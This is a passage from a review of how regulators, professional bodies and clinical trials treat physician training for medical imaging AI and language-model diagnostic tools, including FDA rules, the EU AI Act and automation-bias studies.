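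Suppose radiologists use a tool with 88% sensitivity on 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a clot. The tool misses 120 clots. If radiologists overlook 30% of those, 36 patients go untreated. If about 30% of patients die without treatment and 10% die with it, this would mean about seven additional deaths, or fewer if the clots missed by both the tool and the radiologists are mostly small.

The manufacturer then reduces the risk and judges whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable given the benefits. A tool that leaves 36 patients untreated may still be worth using if radiologists would miss far more clots without it.

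### Why training comes last

ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which lists the safety requirements for devices sold in the EU, makes the same ranking binding on manufacturers.

| Priority | Safeguard | Example for a lung-clot tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design | A classifier that misses fewer clots |
| 2 | Protective measures | Software that recognises a poor-quality scan and displays "not analysed" instead of "no clot detected" |
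| 3 | Safety information and, where appropriate, user training | A warning that the tool often misses small clots, and a course on reading scans it has not flagged |

A manufacturer that could prevent most of the misses by improving the classifier is not allowed to just issue a warning instead. Training comes last because its effect depends on whether people take the course, remember it and apply it when they are busy. The hypothetical figures below continue the lung-clot example.

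| Safeguard added | Clots the tool misses | Share of these that radiologists overlook | Clots missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30% | 36 |
| Better classifier, with 93% sensitivity | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| Training that reaches every radiologist | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Training that reaches the radiologists behind three-quarters of readings | 120 | 22.5% | 27 |

Training that reaches everyone is almost as good as the better classifier here. But the classifier works the same way on every scan, including those read by a temporary radiologist at night, while training helps less when people miss the course or forget it, or when a software update makes it out of date. Radiologists may check a better classifier less carefully, though, so its advantage isn't guaranteed.

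European regulators were once even stricter. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers could not count any reduction in risk from information they gave to users. That was probably too strict, because a warning that a physician reads and follows prevents some harm. Later editions dropped the instruction.

The ranking is awkward for imaging AI because the higher-ranked options can't prevent every error. No classifier finds every clot, and software can't warn the radiologist about a clot it has failed to detect. It can withhold its answer on a blurred scan, but not on an ordinary scan that it gets wrong. The physician has to catch the remaining errors, so manufacturers rely on training for the ones they are least able to prevent in other ways.

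Counting training as a way to reduce risk is legitimate, but it needs evidence. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their safeguards are effective. For training, this should mean showing that trained physicians make fewer errors with the device, since an attendance list shows only that the course took place.

### What US labelling must describe

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Most imaging AI is in class II, which covers devices that need more than the general rules but not the full approval process of class III. The FDA sets extra conditions, called special controls, for each type of class II device.

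The FDA set the special controls for software that marks suspicious areas on an image in the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). They require the device's labelling to describe:

- the intended patients and the intended user
- the reading protocol, such as whether the radiologist looks at the scan before the marks appear
- user training that covers the reading protocol
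- situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients
- how the manufacturer tested the device and what it found

The eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* sets nearly identical rules for software that assesses lesions already found. It requires the labelling to describe "recommended user training".

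The reading protocol matters because a manufacturer only has to show that its device improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions for use. If a company tests its tool with radiologists who form their own opinion before turning on the marks, the test is weak evidence of how well a hospital's radiologists will do with the marks on from the start. Some radiologists in the German screening study departed from the intended use by switching viewers partway through their reading lists. One purpose of training is to keep physicians' use of a tool close to how its manufacturer tested it.

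However, both regulations only require the manufacturer to describe the training. Neither makes a physician complete it or a hospital check that anyone has.

### The 2020 request for regular retraining

One group that commented on the 2020 rules asked the FDA to go further and require periodic retraining, so that clinicians would continue to understand the device and follow the right reading protocol. It also asked for performance data from devices already in use and a quality assurance process specific to each device.

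The FDA rejected all three requests. On retraining, it replied that it had already identified misuse by physicians as a risk, and that the labelling rules would effectively reduce that risk, mainly by requiring a description of the user and the training.

The answer doesn't really address the request, because labelling can explain how to use a device properly on the first day, but the commenter was worried about what happens later. In the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer flags by the second year, long after any introductory course would have ended.

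On performance data, the FDA noted that it had regulated these devices for nearly 20 years without requiring studies after approval. In the previous ten years, it had received no reports of problems with them, and the only recall was of a device that a company had distributed without approval.

This record is weak evidence that the devices worked well. In several large studies, the first mammography software did not make radiologists more accurate, but that finding did not appear in the FDA's reports. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark is unlikely to report a device problem, since false marks are normal for the software.

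### A petition to replace some reviews with training

In October 2025 the imaging company Harrison.ai proposed giving training a much larger role. It petitioned the FDA to let manufacturers sell some new imaging AI without prior review. The petition covered all four types of radiology software described earlier.

The FDA (2025) published the conditions in December. A manufacturer would have needed an earlier clearance for a similar device, and for triage software that clearance would have had to be for triage too. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had to test whether their detection and diagnosis tools improved readers' performance, but the FDA would not have reviewed the results before sale.

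In exchange, the petition offered new safeguards, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarised in its comments. Manufacturers would monitor the device's performance after sale, make the AI's results exportable and put the instructions for use inside the software. They would sell only to sites with a training programme specific to the device, and physicians using it would have to be qualified to interpret the images without it.

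Harrison.ai argues that slow reviews also harm patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company writes that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Its main product checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. Companies typically test such tools in studies where many radiologists read many cases, which Harrison.ai considers expensive and often unlike real practice. If a tool would find cancers that nobody is currently looking for, each month of delay leaves those cancers undetected for longer.

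The American College of Radiology recommended changes in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the agency to refuse it. It called the training requirement an "important risk-mitigation measure" for radiology AI in general, whatever happened to the petition. It also said the requirement was vague. As written, a site could probably have met it with a ten-minute video. The college wanted the FDA to specify what an adequate programme contains, how to verify that it works and keeps running, and who is responsible for it.

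The college's members also worried about who would pay for testing and monitoring AI, since insurers do not pay American radiology practices specifically for this work. Large hospitals might be able to afford it, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition altogether. It argued that the petition would shift risk from developers to patients and clinicians, because an AI failure may be "silent", meaning that a finding is missed or a diagnosis is delayed with no visible malfunction.

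### Should qualified readers make reader studies unnecessary?

The college made another suggestion that is harder to defend. It argued that if every user must be able to interpret images unaided, the FDA might no longer need proof that readers do better with the device and could look at the software's accuracy alone. Harrison.ai favours a similar change because, it says, clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations".

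But qualified physicians do not check AI suggestions reliably enough to support this. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the Cologne experiment. Agarwal and colleagues tested an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but it did not improve their average accuracy. Tests of the software alone would have made it look very useful.

Reader studies have weaknesses too. The participants know they are in a test, the cases contain far more disease than usual, and the participants haven't used the tool long enough to become complacent. These are good reasons to design better studies, but without reader studies the FDA would have no evidence, before a tool is sold, of how physicians respond to its errors.

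### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. If it had not answered within 180 days, the petition would have counted as granted by law. The outcome was uncertain beforehand, because the Trump administration had told the agency to remove barriers for health AI companies (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*).

One factor the FDA considers before exempting a device type is whether changes to the device would either be easy for users to detect before causing harm or not materially increase the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. The petition relied on the first condition, arguing that radiologists readily notice harmful changes.

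According to Carey, the FDA replied that a radiologist may not be able to recognise an error at the time. To recognise one, someone has to compare the AI's output and the radiologist's reading with the patient's true condition, which, for an individual patient, may not be known until the AI's output has already led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, it may take a biopsy to find out.

A change in the tool's performance can be hard to see. In the earlier example, 60 of the 10,000 screened women have cancer. Suppose an update cuts the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

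| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 54 | 48 |
| Healthy women flagged | 994 | 994 |
| All flags | 1,048 | 1,042 |
| Cancers missed by the tool | 6 | 12 |

The tool now misses twice as many cancers, but the radiologist sees only six fewer flags in 10,000 mammograms. Nobody would notice the change without follow-up data. A radiologist who reads every mammogram independently will still find some of the additional cancers the tool misses, but may not think a few unflagged cancers are unusual, because the tool always missed some.

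The petition also required manufacturers to monitor performance across many patients. Once enough diagnoses had come in, this monitoring could reveal the change in this example even if individual radiologists hadn't noticed it. The FDA objected that the manufacturer would decide which monitoring and corrective action were enough, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate each company's plan. Evidence of missed cancers could also take years to arrive.

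The argument also implies that training has limits. A course can teach radiologists to read the scan before looking at the AI's flag, and to be suspicious of the flag when, for example, the scan is blurred or the patient belongs to a group for which the tool performs badly. But it can't tell them whether the AI is wrong about a patient whose scan is ambiguous. Training can make some errors less likely, but it doesn't replace knowing how often the tool is wrong.

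The petition had also argued that few adverse events were linked to these devices. According to Aguilar, the FDA answered that failures such as false positives are not recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews might be one reason the recorded number was low. In its 2020 decision, however, the FDA treated a lack of reports as a reason not to require further data. The two decisions are compatible in practice, since the FDA kept reviews before sale both times. But if false positives go unrecorded, the lack of reports in 2020 was also weak evidence of safety.

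The FDA and Harrison.ai also disagree about what earlier reviews show. Over several years, the FDA had put every application for one category of this software on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had clearance for a similar device. The FDA thinks this shows that an earlier clearance does not prove a company can test its next product properly, while Harrison.ai thinks the problem may be the standard, since every applicant at first fails to meet it.

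The figure alone doesn't show what the holds led to. The reviews were protecting patients if companies mostly responded by improving a device or narrowing its use, but Harrison.ai has a point if they mostly produced more paperwork for the same device. The company wants the FDA to track how often manufacturers remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback, which would help answer the question.

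The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future updates, and the FDA reviews them together with the original device. This speeds up improvements while keeping an outside check on them. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that the plans do not reduce the evidence required for a tool that looks for many findings at once.

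### When a physician's own review replaces the FDA's

For some software that does not analyse images, US law lets the physician's judgement replace a review before sale if the physician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA interprets this condition in its decision-support guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, three weeks after an earlier version.

The guidance describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, such as a false orange alert. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, as when a radiologist overlooks a clot under a grey indicator.

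The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore classifies software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, since it does not accept that clinicians can independently review the software's recommendations. In the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, the clinician has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendation. Training alone isn't enough if the physician has no time to use it. Triage tools for lung clots and brain bleeds are meant for urgent cases, where the FDA considers automation bias most likely.

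The FDA regulates software that analyses medical images, however much time the physician has. In one of its examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnosis, which the physician revises and finalises. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but will do so if the software also analyses the image to produce the findings.

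There is a sensible reason to treat imaging software differently from text-based tools, even though a bad recommendation based on text can be as dangerous as a missed clot. A physician can check a recommendation drawn from a clinical guideline against the guideline itself. An imaging classifier gives only a score or a highlighted region, with no reasoning to examine, so the physician has to interpret the image again. Text-based tools whose reasoning is hard to trace pose the same problem, and the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and to tell the clinician when data are missing.

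### Training in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. A hospital that uses an imaging tool is a deployer, and the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. Most imaging AI will count as high-risk under the act because EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Four of the act's articles deal with training and oversight.

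| Article | Who must act | Main duty | When it applies to medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use AI | Now |
| 9 | Providers | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | From 2 August 2028 |

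Article 9 repeats the ranking from device law. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider how much knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have.

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability did not predict how strongly its false labels influenced their treatment decisions.

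Article 26 puts the corresponding duty on the hospital. The hospital must choose suitable people to oversee the system, support them, follow the instructions for use, and monitor the system's performance. It would not satisfy this article by assigning a radiologist who has completed a course but has no time to check the output or no authority to reject it. Article 26 is the closest the act comes to requiring trained users, whereas the US labelling rules require only a description of the training.

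### The 2026 amendment

Before most of these duties took effect, the EU weakened the one in Article 4 and delayed the others through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026.

Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the new article does not require any particular person to reach a specific level of literacy. The European Commission had wanted to remove the duty from organisations entirely, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

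The European Union says it made the change because a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, especially for smaller companies. This is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but less convincing for a radiology department, where a user who misunderstands the output can miss a cancer. A regulator could ask under the old wording whether staff understood the tool well enough, whereas a hospital can now probably show that it has complied by running a suitable course, even if some radiologists learned little from it.

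Article 26 would fill much of this gap, but the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the act's main requirement on staff training, although manufacturers must still follow the ranking of safeguards in the Medical Device Regulation.

Some hospitals may not have to comply even in 2028. Cuatrecasas explains that a system already on the market before the deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers operators, a term that includes deployers in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published. A hospital that keeps using an old, unchanged imaging tool may therefore have no duty under Article 26 to assign trained staff to oversee it.

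The amendment also lets the Commission reduce duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. It can limit the provider's duties in Articles 9 and 14, which overlap with existing device rules, but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to use trained and competent people would remain.

### The proposal to rely mainly on device law

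A separate pending proposal could still remove that duty. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, as the 2026 amendment has already done for machinery. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in that part of the list, and Articles 4, 9, 14 and 26 are not among them.

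Supporters of the move argue that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. Manufacturers already have to manage risks under device law, and an independent body checks their work. Repeating this work under the AI Act could take money and staff away from testing without making the device any safer.

This argument is much stronger for Articles 9 and 14 than for Article 26. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers and contains little on how a hospital should choose and train the people who use a device. Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission will write the AI Act's requirements for the system itself into the machinery rules. Article 26 is in a different section of the act, on the duties of the organisations involved. If medical devices followed the same model, the requirements on risk management and human oversight could be carried into device law, while the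 hospital's duty to assign trained people might not be. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding an equivalent duty to the Medical Device Regulation.

### A professional standard for users

The American College of Radiology, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, has written its own guidance on what users should know. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated May 2026, is a policy statement on good practice. It is more specific about training than either the FDA's labelling rules or the AI Act.

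It defines a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and also has training in the particular AI model. The practitioner needs both because the first skill doesn't guarantee the second. A radiologist may be excellent at finding clots and still not know that most of a tool's flags will be false when clots are rare. Users should understand:

- what input the model needs and what its output means
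- what use the FDA has cleared it for
- how image quality, the scanner and the patient's characteristics can affect its performance
- how the prevalence of the disease affects its performance

Before introducing a tool, a practice should test it on local data and use the results when training users. Users would then learn how often the tool is wrong at their own hospital, which the manufacturer's figures can't show. The document recommends written training procedures suited to the complexity of the task, and a log of who has completed the training. It also encourages further training after the tool has been in use for some time, so that users can share problems they have noticed. This later training is similar to the retraining that the FDA declined to require in 2020.

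The practice parameter has little force of its own. It mostly recommends and encourages, and its preamble states that it does not set a legal standard of care. It could matter more if the college bases an accreditation programme on it, as planned, because practices seeking accreditation would have a reason to keep the logs and hold the courses.

The definition may also require too much by saying that a qualified end-user must have "the ability to assess the validity of its output". The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because a physician often cannot do this for an individual patient. The requirement makes more sense if it means knowing when the output is likely to be unreliable and when to look for other evidence.

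The college also suggests that practices track how often each physician overrides the AI, to find tools that perform badly and physicians who need more training. The lung-clot study showed that these rates are a poor guide to who needs training unless the practice also checks a sample of accepted and rejected flags against confirmed diagnoses.

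## What does the training consist of, and does it make physicians safer users?

The rules and guidelines that call for training mostly leave its content to whoever runs the course. In practice, training takes three forms. General AI literacy training covers how models learn, what they are good at and why they fail. Device training covers one product, including what its flags mean and which patients the manufacturer tested it on. In error practice, physicians work through cases in which the AI is wrong and then learn which of its errors they accepted.

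Most courses for radiologists teach general AI literacy. Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert (2021), in *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, analysed 100 programmes offered in 2019 and the first half of 2020, and 80% were short, stand-alone sessions. According to a later review, *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, most studies of such teaching still concern basic concepts such as neural networks, along with ethics and the likely effects of AI on health care. This background is useful, but it doesn't teach a radiologist to tell whether a particular alert is correct.

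It is hard to say whether any of these courses makes physicians safer users of AI. In each of the main trials, either all the physicians had taken a course or none had, so the researchers could not compare trained physicians with untrained ones.

### The joint radiology syllabus

The American College of Radiology, the RSNA, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine have agreed on what people who work with imaging AI should know. Their syllabus, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025), lists separate competencies for users of AI, purchasers, physicians who advise developers, and developers.

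Users should know that AI has "distinctly non-human failure modes". Kitamura and colleagues consider this knowledge vital for reducing automation bias. Users should also know whom to tell if a model suddenly performs worse, and should read the FDA labelling to learn what the tool is cleared for.

The syllabus also covers explanations. Some models are designed to show why they reached an answer. Others come with what the syllabus calls pseudo-explanations, such as heat maps made afterwards. These may be less reliable, so a radiologist who mistakes a heat map for the model's reasoning may trust it too much.

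Purchasers, by contrast, should learn to check whether the manufacturer's figures come from patients like their own, and to budget for monitoring the tool after installation. Training purchasers and users separately makes sense in a large hospital with a purchasing committee, but in a small practice the same radiologist may need to learn both roles.

Kitamura and colleagues describe their document as "a syllabus, not a curriculum", and they deliberately prescribe no teaching method. A teacher could cover automation bias with a single slide or with an afternoon of cases containing planted errors. How to teach it is the most important choice, because a physician can know what automation bias is and still follow a wrong suggestion.

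Device training at least prevents basic misunderstandings, such as assuming that a scan is clear because no alert appeared, when the software never analysed it. It is unclear whether training does more. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Yu and colleagues in which 140 radiologists received an introduction to an AI system for chest X-rays. The effects of the AI still varied widely across 15 diagnostic tasks. Qunaibi and colleagues suggest that better training might have produced more consistent results, but Yu's study did not separate the effect of the introduction from that of the AI.

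### Courses on language models

The longest course in the main trials was a 20-hour one that physicians in Pakistan took before two experiments with ChatGPT. It covered what language models can do, how to evaluate their output critically, and prompt engineering (wording requests to get better answers). According to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led the first experiment, physicians also learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. The course combined general AI literacy with a good deal of instruction in one product.

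*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a much shorter exercise for second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and said how much the chatbot had influenced them.

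Of 185 students, 65 ranked the diagnoses more accurately after using the chatbot, 26 ranked them less accurately, and 94 did about as well as before. The weakest students improved the most. Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers were better as a result.

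All the students attended the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture protected anyone. Some of the 26 might also have given up a good answer without a chatbot. Still, the result is a good reason to review the case with a teacher afterwards, as Hayden and colleagues recommend, because a student who can't tell good influence from bad needs someone to point out which it was.

### Practising on the machine's mistakes

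The idea of error practice comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a part such as a valve broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

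All the students learned to find faults without the aid and heard a warning that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes on how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Only 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had experienced misses had also checked more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

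When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Radiologists may not get the same chance to learn from a failure. In the simulator, an unreported fault soon drives the cabin's oxygen or pressure out of range, but a radiologist who overlooks a clot under a grey indicator may never hear about it.

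The protection also did not extend to a wrong diagnosis. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Bahner and colleagues found that students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while the aid was silent. If radiologists learn the same way, practice on clots that the software missed will make them search more carefully under a grey indicator but won't help them reject a false orange alert. A course would then need to include both missed clots and false alerts.

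About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had first called up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, but followed it anyway. A course that only teaches people to check the readings will therefore not prevent this kind of error.

Another, more pessimistic review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two positions are closer than they look, because Bahner's training prevented many but not all errors of one type and had no effect on another type. So training may well reduce automation bias without coming close to eliminating it.

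*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review about treating severe infections, recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, as well as habits such as making one's own assessment before looking at the AI's.

The feedback in such simulations matters. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw every patient's outcome, but nobody told them when a label was wrong, and they still trusted the AI's useless labels. Bahner's students got feedback on the faults themselves. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggests that physicians trained in clinical research might do better because they are used to testing hypotheses against outcomes, but the experiments did not examine this.

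### When scepticism costs more than it saves

Training physicians with examples of AI errors could also do harm, by making them doubt a tool that is usually right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range.

Even a small loss of trust matters when the tool is accurate. Suppose the tool is right in 95% of cases and, as in the earlier example, physicians are right 90% of the time when its advice is right and 40% when it is wrong.

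| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 87.5% |
| After training that only helps against wrong advice | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| After training that also causes some doubt about right advice | 88% | 60% | 86.6% |

The training in the last row makes physicians much better at resisting wrong advice but slightly less accurate overall. With a tool this accurate, each percentage point of accuracy lost when the advice is right cancels 19 points gained when it is wrong. The calculation counts all errors equally, so a hospital might still prefer this training if the errors it prevents are missed cancers and the ones it causes are unnecessary scans.

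A course built around the AI's mistakes can easily lead physicians to overestimate its error rate. If the AI is wrong in a third of the practice cases, they may expect it to be wrong that often in the clinic. The same course would also need to teach them the tool's real error rate and how the prevalence of a disease changes the chance that a result is correct.

### Untrained physicians with a chatbot

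Interest in training physicians to use language models grew after a disappointing trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, a leading model then but now long out of date, in addition to their usual resources. The rest could use any resource except a language model.

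For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

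Nobody had taught these physicians how to use the model, and 14 of the 50 had used it at most once. Goh and colleagues, however, had refined their own prompt over several attempts before running the model alone. They therefore suggested that training in prompting might help. This is reasonable, but the physicians may also have received good answers and rejected them, in which case better prompts would change little.

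The trial offers weak evidence that experience with the model may help. Among physicians who already used it more than once a month, those with access scored 5 points higher than those without, while among the others there was essentially no difference. But the interval for that 5-point difference runs from −7 to 16, and physicians who choose to use a chatbot often may also differ from the others in ways besides experience.

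Physicians can also benefit from the same model on a different task. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial that began the same month, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The review notes that the two trials' results may differ because of the tasks, the information in the cases or the scoring. Such factors could also explain differences between either trial and a later one that might otherwise be credited to training.

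### Trained physicians with and without the model

The next trial found a very large effect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 licensed physicians in Pakistan who completed an experiment between December 2024 and May 2025, after taking the course on language models. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least 10 hours of training, and LUMS says the physicians received 20. The researchers then randomly chose which physicians could use GPT-4o, a newer model.

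Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

This is strong evidence that access to GPT-4o helped these physicians with these cases. The trial did not measure how much the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Physicians with the model could have scored far higher than those without it even if the 20 hours of training had been useless. The trial's report nevertheless concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS states that access to AI tools alone is not sufficient. Either claim may be true, but the trial could not test it without an untrained group.

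The American trial can't serve as the missing group, because the two trials differed in far more than the training. The American figures below are medians, and the Pakistani figures are means. The Pakistani score for the model alone is calculated from its reported 11.5-point lead over the physicians who used it.

| | American trial | Pakistani trial |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the study | None | Both groups |
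| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 43% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 71% |
| Model alone | 92% | About 83% |

The American physicians had much less to gain. Based on the adjusted differences, they closed about an eighth of the gap between physicians without the model and the model alone, while the Pakistani physicians closed about 70% of theirs. The course may have contributed to this difference. But a physician who scores 43% alone has good reason to accept most of the model's suggestions, and needs no training to do so. An American physician who scores 74% alone will have better reasons to disagree with the model and may be more inclined to overrule it.

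The trial's scoring also favoured copying the model's answers. A Pakistani physician who pasted every case into the model and submitted its answer would have scored about 83%, more than the average physician who used the model with judgement. The result therefore can't show that the physicians had learned to evaluate the AI's output critically.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told LUMS that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. This is encouraging, but some of the 31% is probably chance, since even two equally good participants would each score higher on some cases.

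### Trained physicians with wrong advice

A second Pakistani trial, in the summer of 2025, tested what trained physicians do when the model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o for each one. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

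| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Each wrong recommendation probably had about twice the effect shown in these figures. If the scores are averages over all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the three altered cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who did may have been around 40 points.

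These physicians still lost 14 points when given the altered recommendations, despite 20 hours of training that included instruction in evaluating AI output. The trial can't show how much the training helped, if at all. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points or the same 14, but none were given the altered recommendations. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues added to the tool and also studied only trained physicians.

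The harm from the wrong advice is also less certain than it looks. The comparison group had correct advice in the same cases, so part of the difference in scores comes from losing good help. Even a physician who spotted every error and worked the case out alone would have scored lower than a colleague to whom the model had given the answer. The published averages imply that physicians given wrong advice scored roughly 57% to 62% in the altered cases. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians without the model scored only 43%. The physicians differed and the cases may have too, so this comparison does not prove that wrong advice was better than none. Showing that it was worse would have required a group working without AI.

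One could object that any wrong information, such as a mistaken note from a colleague, might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial would then have measured how misleading information affects people in general, rather than anything specific to AI.

The objection is valid about causation, because no group received the same errors from another source. A language model's fluent, confident prose might make it more persuasive than other sources, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

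The source of an error makes no difference to the patient. A hospital that introduces a language model has to know how often its physicians will accept the model's mistakes, even if they would accept a colleague's just as readily. The registration, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, also states that trained doctors should be able to identify the errors, so the researchers at least intended the physicians to be able to catch them.

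The objection matters more for course design. If physicians are vulnerable to any confident suggestion, lessons on how language models work may not address the problem. A course might do better to teach the habit of looking for evidence against a diagnosis, whatever its source.

### A course and a chatbot at the same time

The largest of these studies, by Qunaibi and colleagues, included 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries. The physicians took a multiple-choice test without AI, watched a 1.5-hour recorded course, and then took a second test of similar difficulty in which they could use GPT-4. Two versions of the test alternated between participants, so nobody answered the same questions twice.

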